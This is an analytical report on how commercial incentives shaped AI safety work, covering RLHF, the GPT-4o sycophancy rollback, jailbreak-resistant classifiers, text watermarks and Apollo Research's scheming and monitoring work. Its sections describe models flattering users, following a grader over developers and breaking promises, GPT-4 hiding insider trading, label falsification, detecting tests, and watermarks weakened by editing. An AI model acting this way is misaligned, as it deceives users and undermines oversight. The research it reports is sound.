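The improvement also took little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. A company could please its customers more by applying RLHF to a small model than by offering a model a hundred times the size, and the small model costs less to run.

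In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. It also gives a commercial reason to reduce the alignment tax (the performance a model can lose on some tasks through alignment training): developers are less likely to adopt a technique that makes models worse at things people care about.

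Commercial use affected what the training aimed at. When a customer's request might be harmful, the labelers prioritized helpfulness during training, because teaching the model when to refuse involved difficult decisions that Ouyang and colleagues left for later. In the final evaluation, the labelers prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. The researchers also acknowledged that they were implicitly aligning the model to what customers valued, which might not be in the interests of the customers' own users. For instance, a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

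Product work took up the time of only part of OpenAI's RLHF safety team, and the team's original line of research continued. According to Christiano, some members began putting the method into production, and that work grew into a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Others went on, as originally planned, to study tasks in which people need help from AI to judge an answer. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

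ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, except that human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The company said the chatbot was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", hoping users would report problems it didn't yet know about.

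### The flattering update

By 2025 OpenAI was also training its models on the reactions of ChatGPT's users. In late April it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

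OpenAI's training combined many reward signals, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for its models, and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

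An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of several signals. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 1.2 points higher. With only the main signal, the honest answer leads by 0.8, and at β = 0.2 the formula from the business plan example gives 2% flattering answers. If one new signal takes a quarter of the weight, the honest answer still leads by 0.3, but the model flatters 18% of the time. If both new signals take a quarter each, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and the model flatters 73% of the time. OpenAI has not published its real weights or said how the model behaved with each change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

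Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of that process. The formal tests mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' vague impression and released the model.

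The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, how often users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company had just trained the model on those clicks. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably do well in such a test.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to test for sycophancy, let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

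The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode is the clearest evidence that commercial use redirected RLHF. In 2022 the preferences came from labelers who followed written instructions and had no personal interest in the answer. In 2025 they also came from users rating answers about their own lives and plans, who had more reason to enjoy praise. OpenAI didn't say that it added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to increase revenue, and a thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong. But in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A company that wants people to keep using its product will always be tempted to do that. The quick reversal is evidence against commercial redirection, since OpenAI withdrew an update that its data showed people liked.

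### Learning what the grader wants

Sycophancy is one way for a model to please whoever scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for a more general tendency to do whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, even when the developers want something else. Ordinary tests can't detect this tendency, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developers.

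Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed about the grader. They made two copies of a snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through training. They trained one on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. They didn't put these claims in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or realized that it was being tested. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

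| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise almost as often before it had seen any invented documents, so the 87% is close to its normal behavior. The 9% is more revealing because it shows that the late model could keep its promises, and mostly did when it thought the grader would reward that. Later snapshots also tended to side more with the grader across 14 other coding tests, though more strongly in some than in others. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, a model with freely available weights, with a version that had learned to cheat on its tests. The average shift towards the grader's wishes was 33 percentage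 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

These results are limited evidence about RLHF. The training run was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so the snapshots weren't the model that customers used. The experiment also can't show that commercial pressure caused the problem, since a university that trained a model the same way might well get the same result. But companies are greatly increasing this kind of training, and Højmark and colleagues expect it to produce more grader-following, because guessing what the grader will reward works in almost every task.

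The finding also complicates the idea of a negative alignment tax. A model that does what its grader rewards will look helpful, sell well and pass many safety tests. Its developers may not learn that it was following the grader until the grader is missing or mistaken. The 2017 robot hand was a simple example, and the researchers could fix it because they could see in the video that the hand was empty.

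### Was it good for safety?

Christiano still defended the early work in 2023, saying that researchers can learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that more ambitious ways of supervising AI build on RLHF. Christiano also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Christiano guessed that their own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

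One commenter on the essay strongly disagreed. ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months. The commenter argued that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that it owed most of its success to RLHF, which was roughly all that separated it from GPT-3. Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model and was free and easy to use, and that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

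Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. The commenter had meant $10 billion of investment out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because this money seemed more likely than most AI investment to go towards the most powerful systems. The commenter worried even more that ChatGPT had brought large and less careful companies into the race. All of these figures are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only part of it.

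The best evidence on that part would be a comparison of similar models with and without RLHF. Commenters suggested two comparisons, but neither settles how much RLHF was worth. One compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated answers, with text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences, but another participant noted that the two might also have learned from different data. The other comparison was with Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users. The critic argued that Sydney was what a company got without RLHF, and that nobody could sell it. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and others thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly.

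Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if companies would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. He is right, but if the work gave researchers a year's head start on the harder problems, it would also have given companies the same head start on commercial chatbots.

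The head start seems to have been worth less than Christiano had hoped. Christiano expected the more ambitious methods to start giving interesting results on models much smaller than GPT-3, but was wrong by about a factor of 100 in size. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 either. Christiano considered this the most convincing argument against the early work, since researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied something that worked on small models. There is a rough estimate of RLHF's downside, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much safety research it had made possible.

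A different defense is that mass use exposed flaws that no laboratory would have found. Ouyang and colleagues welcomed feedback from real customers because earlier alignment research had mostly relied on theory and toy problems. In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen much of even a year earlier. A laboratory with 40 labelers would have struggled to predict this change in use.

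The episode is weaker support than it looks. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* says that the problems became apparent only from users' reports, but also that testers had felt something was off. Goodfire thinks better tools for looking inside the model could have traced that feeling to its cause, though it sells such tools and so has an interest in saying this. Either way, OpenAI had a warning from inside the company and released the update because users liked it. Mass use produced the misleading number behind that decision, and also the correction after the launch.

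Users are also good at finding only some kinds of flaw. They can notice flattery, but they can't see whether an honest answer depends on what the model predicts its grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues needed unreleased model snapshots and a controlled experiment to find that out. RLHF's commercial success probably helped fund the large models they studied, but customers' complaints would not have led them to the result.

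### From published recipe to private data

In 2017, neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was selling a product that depended on RLHF, and their researchers published nearly everything a competitor would need. OpenAI shared its hand-written reward function for the backflip so that others could try it, and DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that safety research "needs to be open and collaborative".

The InstructGPT paper was still very open about the method. It gave the formulas, the size of each dataset and the rules for choosing labelers, and OpenAI released samples of the models' answers. It did not release the customers' prompts or the labelers' rankings. Even a nonprofit would have had to keep some of this secret, because customers had typed personal information into their prompts. But without the rankings, other researchers couldn't check what the labelers had rewarded or train the same reward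 model.

OpenAI also described its InstructGPT models in January 2022, more than a year after it had made a test version available to customers. By then the models it was selling used a slightly different training method, which it promised to describe later. Outside researchers could therefore study the InstructGPT paper carefully and still be wrong about the product, as the argument over text-davinci-002 shows.

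OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in a short announcement that outlined how trainers had written conversations and ranked the model's answers. The announcement did not include the conversations, the rankings, or the number of either. The general method was now common knowledge, but competitors couldn't copy the supply of human judgments, which a popular chatbot adds to every day. RLHF may have spread despite its commercial value because a company could publish the method and still keep an advantage. That would be harder with a technique that needed no private data.

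The sycophancy episode brought some openness back. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison, who had criticized OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin", was delighted with the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The second explanation described how OpenAI tested updates and decided whether to release them, which the ChatGPT announcement had not done. But it left out the weights on the reward signals, the ratings and the test results, which another researcher would need to find out whether the thumbs-up button caused the sycophancy.

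## Which safety features reach users and which are held back

RLHF spread because customers preferred the models it produced. Many other safety features mainly protect people who aren't customers, and some make the product slower or more irritating, but companies have shipped several of them. The simplest hypothesis is that companies ship features that benefit the buyer and hold back those that benefit third parties. Content filters and text watermarks are a good test because companies have made different decisions about them and have published some of the drawbacks.

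### Filters for the buyer and filters for everyone else

A content classifier is an AI model, usually a small one, that reads what people ask a chatbot or what the chatbot answers and flags forbidden subjects. A shop with a chatbot on its website can use one to catch answers that insult customers. OpenAI lets developers check text with a moderation model for free, and Meta has released the weights of its Llama Guard models for anyone to run. Both fit the hypothesis, because the business that installs the filter also benefits from it.

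Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a harder case. They are meant to stop its Claude models from helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they mostly benefit the possible victims of an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example questions and answers for each category, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through.

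Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused far more requests than later ones. Anthropic then trained a more tolerant version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The human attacks were on the earlier version, so their results and these figures are for different systems.

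Sharma and colleagues considered those drawbacks acceptable for a product. A year later, another Anthropic team wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that the same drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system, and tried to reduce them.

### Cutting the cost

The team first had a single classifier read each answer together with the question. This caught more attacks but needed 50% more computing than the previous version. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front, which used about a third as much computing, and sent only the roughly 10% of exchanges it flagged to the larger one. Together, the two use about 43% as much computing as running the larger classifier on every exchange (0.33 + 0.10). The small classifier can flag too many exchanges without much harm, because flagging only sends an exchange to the larger classifier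 for another check.

The last change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

| Version | Computing cost (previous version = 100) | Serious failures per million attack queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
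| Previous version | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The latest version saves a great deal of computing. If the previous version increased the computing needed to run a model by about a quarter, as the 2025 one did, the latest increases it by less than 1%. Refusals fell less than they first appear to. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the previous version in their own table refused only 0.073%. The probe also refused more than the version just before it.

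The evidence that the filter also became stronger is weak. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 queries against the latest version and 13 in 695,000 against the previous one. If both versions were equally strong and failures came at random, testers would find about 3.7 failures in the latest version on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The prizes and test questions also changed between rounds. Anthropic clearly made the filter much cheaper, with no sign that this weakened it.

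### Paying for a blunt filter

Customers had little reason to ask for any of this. Sharma and colleagues worked under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own commitments on managing the dangers of more capable models. Because a company can always rewrite its policy, Anthropic's response when a filter became expensive is more convincing evidence.

That happened with Claude Fable 5, which could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. A less capable model, Opus 5, answered the blocked questions instead. In a small outside test, seconds0 put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics,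 philosophy and econometrics, and 57% of the other 75. The test doesn't measure the rate in everyday use, but a filter that blocks high-school biology is far more restrictive than one that refuses 0.05% of requests.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer of these switches to Opus 5 on biology questions. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the filter. When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic also accepted a drawback in programming, a large part of what its customers pay for. It said that a new security classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

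These filters count against the simple hypothesis, since customers were inconvenienced by protection that mostly went to others. But the filters also helped Anthropic commercially. It says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic had ruled out selling Fable 5 unguarded, so even a very annoying filter was better for business than having no product to sell during that time.

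### A pattern in the choice of words

Text watermarks cost much less to run. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would work well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally, a random number decides which one the model writes. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words decide instead, so anyone with the key can later check whether the words fit the pattern it produces.

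SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method for watermarking text, chooses words through a kind of tournament. In a simplified version with one round, a secret key assigns each candidate word a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss, and the numbers change whenever the preceding words do. The model draws two candidates according to their usual probabilities and keeps the one with a 1. If they tie, it keeps either one.

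Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time both draws are the same word, which has a 1 with probability 1/2. Otherwise the draws differ, and at least one of the two words has a 1 with probability 3/4. The word the model writes therefore has a 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in text written without the key. The key favors "grey" as often as "overcast", so over many sentences each still appears half the time.

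To test a passage, the detector counts the ones. In 200 choices, unmarked text averages 100 ones and watermarked text averages 125. If the detector requires at least 117, it wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked passages and catches about 89% of watermarked ones. With 50 choices and a similar false-positive rate, it catches about a quarter of watermarked passages. Words the model has no freedom to choose add no evidence, so a watermark is weaker in code and factual writing than in a short story.

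Google compared watermarked and ordinary answers in about 20 million Gemini chatbot responses. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no difference in quality. Nature Asia (2024) adds that the extra computing was negligible. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes a post by the writer John Gruber, who still objects that a writing tool shouldn't sacrifice "an iota" of clarity to embed hidden clues. A watermark will sometimes pick the worse of two words, but in the simplified version it does so no more often than an ordinary random number would.

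### OpenAI waited and Google went ahead

By August 2024, OpenAI had been debating a text watermark for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Decoder (2024). Search Engine Journal reports that internal documents described the watermark as "99.9% effective". In a worldwide survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, almost 30% said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, picked out the passage on the surveys as the key to why OpenAI hadn't released the watermark.

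OpenAI gave a technical reason. In a statement quoted in the blog post *Watermarking AI output, again*, it said the watermark survived local changes such as paraphrasing but was less robust when someone translated or reworded the whole text. This weakness makes the watermark less useful to teachers and readers. The surveys also give a commercial reason. More people threaten to leave a service than actually leave, but even if only one in ten of those who said they would use ChatGPT less had left, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its users over a feature that brought in no money.

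Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024 and released the code that October. Google's users had much less reason to worry that the watermark would get them caught, so the release is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the similar technique, kind of product and year suggest. Even in 2026, Google staff wrote in a developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, that the public had no tool for checking text from Gemini's API. The open-source detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys.

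Google released the code for SynthID-Text, Gemini's watermark, but kept the key private, so the release didn't expose the watermark. OpenAI similarly published its RLHF method but kept the rankings private. Google's release did help other developers, including Anthropic, which based Claude's watermark on SynthID-Text two years later.

The two companies also differed in ways unrelated to watermarks. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so annoying some chatbot users posed less of a risk to its business. Comparing OpenAI's treatment of images and text avoids this problem because the company is the same. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that the company began attaching signed origin labels to images in 2024. OpenAI added invisible watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, with a public checking tool. Text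 came last. Images are technically easier to mark because they can't be reworded, but people are probably also less likely to hide the use of AI in a picture than in an essay or a report.

### When the law required it

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can recognize them as synthetic, according to the United Nations University. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to whyaiman's *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now In Force*.

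In October, OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex for eligible users in the EU. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the watermark stays off by default elsewhere, although API customers in any country can switch it on. This is the best evidence that the law made the difference, because the same company turned on the same technique by default only where the law required it. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, but says it does so because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. By November it had extended the watermark to many older models, which are listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

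The law also led some buyers to support watermarking. A business that builds a product on someone else's model must itself mark the text, but it can rely on the model's watermark if there is one. In the Google forum thread, the developer of a small game and the maker of a WhatsApp assistant for Spanish restaurants both asked whether Gemini's text carried a watermark. A staff member first said that it didn't and that Google had no plans to add one, but later said that it did. The developers still had a problem because they read the European Commission's guidelines as also requiring an available way to detect the mark.

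Other customers were less pleased. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press office's own writing could carry an AI watermark even if the office used Claude only to tidy it up or translate it. Anthropic replied that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, though a translation by Claude does carry it.

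Companies still hold back their detection tools. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organizations apply to use its detector. Anthropic's is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, along with companies that must check their own output. Scott Aaronson, who once worked at OpenAI, proposed this family of watermarks in 2022. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, reported on December 2 that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective tools.

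The errors OpenAI's detector makes are a respectable reason to restrict it. At a target of 1% false alarms, it catches about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. After someone changes a quarter of the words, detection falls to 17%. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short psychology answers, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. The detector would catch about 80 of those and wrongly flag about nine that students wrote themselves, so about one flag in ten would be false. Most students who had edited ChatGPT's text would escape detection. OpenAI cites the risk of both errors, and a nonprofit with no customers might make the same decision. But the restriction also spares OpenAI the reaction it found in its survey, and outsiders can't tell which reason counted for more.

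### Who loses when the feature works

The simple hypothesis explains the moderation tools and OpenAI's decision in 2024, but its prediction about Anthropic's weapons filters is wrong. The alignment tax doesn't explain the difference either. OpenAI held back watermarking even though it barely affected quality and needed almost no extra computing, while Anthropic kept working on a filter that had increased its computing by almost a quarter.

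It helps more to ask whether customers lose out when a feature works or when it fails. A weapons filter that works perfectly would hinder people who want weapons and some biologists whose legitimate work looks similar. Other customers lose out only from a filter's mistakes and cost, which engineers can reduce. A watermark detector harms customers who pass off a chatbot's writing as their own, and engineers can't fix this by improving the detector, because a perfect one would expose all of them.

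| Feature | Who gains | Customers who lose if it works | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation models | The business running the chatbot | Few | Offered freely |
| Anthropic's weapons filters | Possible victims of an attack | Would-be attackers, some biologists | Shipped, then made cheaper |
| OpenAI's text watermark, 2024 | Teachers and readers | People hiding their use of AI | Held back |
| Google's text watermark, 2024 | Whoever Google lets check | Few, since the public can't check | Shipped |
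| Text watermarks under EU law, 2026 | Businesses that must mark their text, approved checkers | Some people hiding their use of AI | Shipped, with restricted detectors |

A company will probably ship a safety feature that benefits outsiders if the feature harms customers only when it malfunctions and the company has its own reason to ship it, such as an internal policy that requires it before launch. If the feature harms many customers even when it works, the company will probably hold it back, or ship it without the harmful part, until something outside the market intervenes. A law is especially effective because it binds competitors too. About 190 organizations signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, so a user who dislikes watermarks has fewer alternatives. Lawsuits may have a similar effect, as they did with Character.AI, but they affect one company at a time.

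This rule comes from the same few cases it explains, so it needs testing on others. Age checks on chatbots would be a good test, since an effective check turns away paying customers.

### What researchers are asked to improve

Anthropic's researchers set a commercial limit on refusals before they measured how well a classifier stopped attacks. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues first adjusted each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then counted the attacks it missed. In effect, they got as much protection as they could within that limit. The launch of Fable 5 came closer to the opposite approach, in which a company decides how much danger it will accept and tolerates the resulting refusals.

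A limit on refusals isn't necessarily bad for safety, since without one a researcher could block every attack by blocking everything. The need to save computing power also led the team to a technique that may protect better. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, the probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. Probes came out of interpretability research, so the pressure to cut costs gave some of that work a practical use. OpenAI had a similar incentive and also built a two-stage filter, although its first stage looks for dangerous topics rather than jailbreaks.

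Commercial pressure is stronger on some errors than on others. A company sees its computing bill every month and hears from customers whose harmless questions it refused, but it may never find out if its filter misses someone planning an attack. Anthropic partly made up for this by paying people to look for such failures, but 1,700 hours of testing is a small sample compared with a month of real traffic.

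The incentive to improve watermark detection is weaker still. OpenAI says it will release its watermarking technology as open source, which would let outside researchers try to make the watermark harder to remove by editing. If they succeed, OpenAI will lose its best public argument for restricting the detector, and the users who said they would leave will have more reason to do so.

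## Safety groups that became companies

The filters and watermarks came from companies that already had customers. Apollo Research, Ought and several university groups started with a research question and found most of their customers later, so their earlier work can be compared with their later work. Apollo is the best documented, because it dates most of its publications and has described its plans several times since 2023. Since becoming a company, it has kept studying deceptive AI at about the same rate and has added work on monitoring.

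### Apollo as a nonprofit

Apollo started in May 2023 to study AI models that deceive the people they work for. For that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, it ran an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a stock trader. The model traded on an inside tip and then hid this from its manager. Apollo also had an interpretability team and a small team that advised governments.

Apollo Research was already selling its expertise before its conversion in January 2026 brought in investors and a product. After one year, Apollo Research (2024) reported seven philanthropic funding sources and two commercial contracts. Its early customers included Britain's AI Safety Institute, which hired it to build tests for deception. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), its commercial income that year came from customers such as governments and leading AI companies.

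For its first six months as a nonprofit, Apollo shared none of its interpretability research because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable AI. It later said that the lack of outside feedback had hurt its work more than expected. Comparing the company with a nonprofit that published everything would therefore exaggerate any increase in secrecy.

In both of those updates, Apollo complained about fundraising, which took up much of its leaders' time. It couldn't match industry salaries or make firm offers quickly enough, and it lost some of the people it wanted to industry. At the end of 2024 it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year.

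From about the second quarter of 2025, Apollo intended to work on control. Control means designing safeguards that reduce the danger even if a model is competently working against its developers. Monitors are one such safeguard, so Apollo was already interested in this area more than a year before it announced its investors.

Apollo also wanted to become a center for interpretability research outside the big AI companies, because it thought most work in the field followed those companies' directions too closely. It was looking for a large funder for this. But the last interpretability paper on its research list appeared in February 2025, 11 months before the conversion. Sharkey, the co-founder who had led the team, now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

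Apollo Research stopped publishing interpretability work while it was still a nonprofit. Someone comparing only 2024 with 2026 would miss this and probably blame the conversion. The possibility of converting may still have influenced the decision. Apollo says it had publicly considered becoming a PBC since its launch in 2023, so its leaders could have been choosing topics with a company in mind well before it converted.

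### Counting what Apollo published

The table counts Apollo's output in the 320 days before and the 320 days after its conversion on January 20, 2026. Most entries come from *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's list of its research and model tests, and an earlier version of that list. The rest come from its pages on governance and monitoring, its blog and its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. Apollo uses "scheming" to mean a model covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

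| Type of output | March 6, 2025 to January 19, 2026 | January 20 to December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on scheming | 6 | 4 |
| Tests of new models for their developers | 6 | 7 |
| Governance | 4 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0 |
| Research on monitoring | 0 | 5 |
| Proposals for testing inside AI companies | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 23 |

Apollo's scheming research and tests of new models together fell only from 12 outputs to 11. Their share of its total output fell from 75% to 48% because Apollo published more on other subjects. Someone looking only at the shares could wrongly conclude that Apollo had abandoned a third of its original work.

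The total leaves out two product announcements from early 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo examined but declined to assess formally. Three of the later outputs, two on governance and one on monitoring, have no exact date. The monitoring post describes work from September 2026, and the governance posts appear above a May 2026 post in a list that otherwise seems to run from newest to oldest.

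These counts are so small that minor decisions about what to include affect the comparison. Apollo published a research agenda, *We Need A Science of Scheming*, one day before it announced the conversion. Counting that agenda as the new company's work would change the totals from 12 before the conversion and 11 after to 11 before and 12 after. A short blog post also counts as much as a paper that took a year, and the lists leave out at least one joint study that appeared on OpenAI's website.

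Apollo also grew from seven people to 15 in its first year and hired five more in the second half of 2024. In May 2026 it had three people in a new San Francisco office and wanted at least ten there by the end of the year. If the staff has kept growing, Apollo probably produces less work on scheming per employee than it used to, even though the number of outputs has held up.

The number of model tests depends partly on how often AI developers release models and ask for help. Apollo lists four tests in the 320 days before the table's first period, six in that period and seven in the next, so the increase began before the conversion. OpenAI developed the models in four of the six tests in the first period and five of the seven in the second, so Apollo relies on one company's cooperation about as much as it did before the conversion.

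Apollo Research's work on scheming has changed more in kind than in amount. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo made testing existing models its second priority because those tests can't show what the next generation will do. Its first priority is now to find out whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Apollo's later papers fit this change, including the one on models learning to please their grader.

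Commercial pressure is a poor explanation for that shift, because AI developers have much more use for a test of the model they are about to release than for a general theory of models that don't exist yet. Apollo had a scientific reason to change, since models had become better at recognizing tests. In September 2026, for example, it tested GPT-6 Astra for three days and found that the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

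### Watcher

Apollo's new monitoring work is easier to link to the conversion. The venture fund 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, and nine other investors joined. Apollo said they offered more money than it took. It used the money to build a product, while philanthropists kept funding its governance work and some of its research. The conversion also came with board seats for directors who may put the mission first, and the company bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit.

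The product, Watcher, came out in February 2026 in partnership with Tailscale, a networking company. It supervises coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. One part, Watcher Live, checks an agent's next action against what the user asked for, and can block the action or steer the agent back to the task. For instance, if someone asks for a bug fix and the agent tries to alter the live version of a website, Watcher can stop it and give a reason. The other part, Watcher Analyze, searches current and past sessions for failures and alerts the security team.

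Apollo Research originally described a broader ambition in *Apollo's product vision* (2026), which starts with single agents, then moves on to teams of agents and eventually whole companies made up of them. Such companies would need ways to settle disagreements and correct mistakes, as human institutions do. Anyone selling a monitor for today's coding agents could use that vision to justify many different products, so it is weak evidence of what Apollo will build.

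Apollo's monitoring team has a research half and a product half. Apollo says that researchers develop monitors, engineers put them into Watcher, and what happens in customers' systems helps improve the next version. It has promised to publish research papers, as well as risk reports based on large-scale use.

Apollo has published some of this research. In July, it reported how well 16 language models could rate the severity of coding agents' failures from 1 to 10, using three datasets and five kinds of failure. That month it also published a post on which instructions make a good monitor. These findings are of practical use to anyone who sells monitoring, and to other researchers. But none of the monitoring posts Apollo had listed by November was a risk report based on customers' use of Watcher, the kind of research that a laboratory without customers would find hardest to produce.

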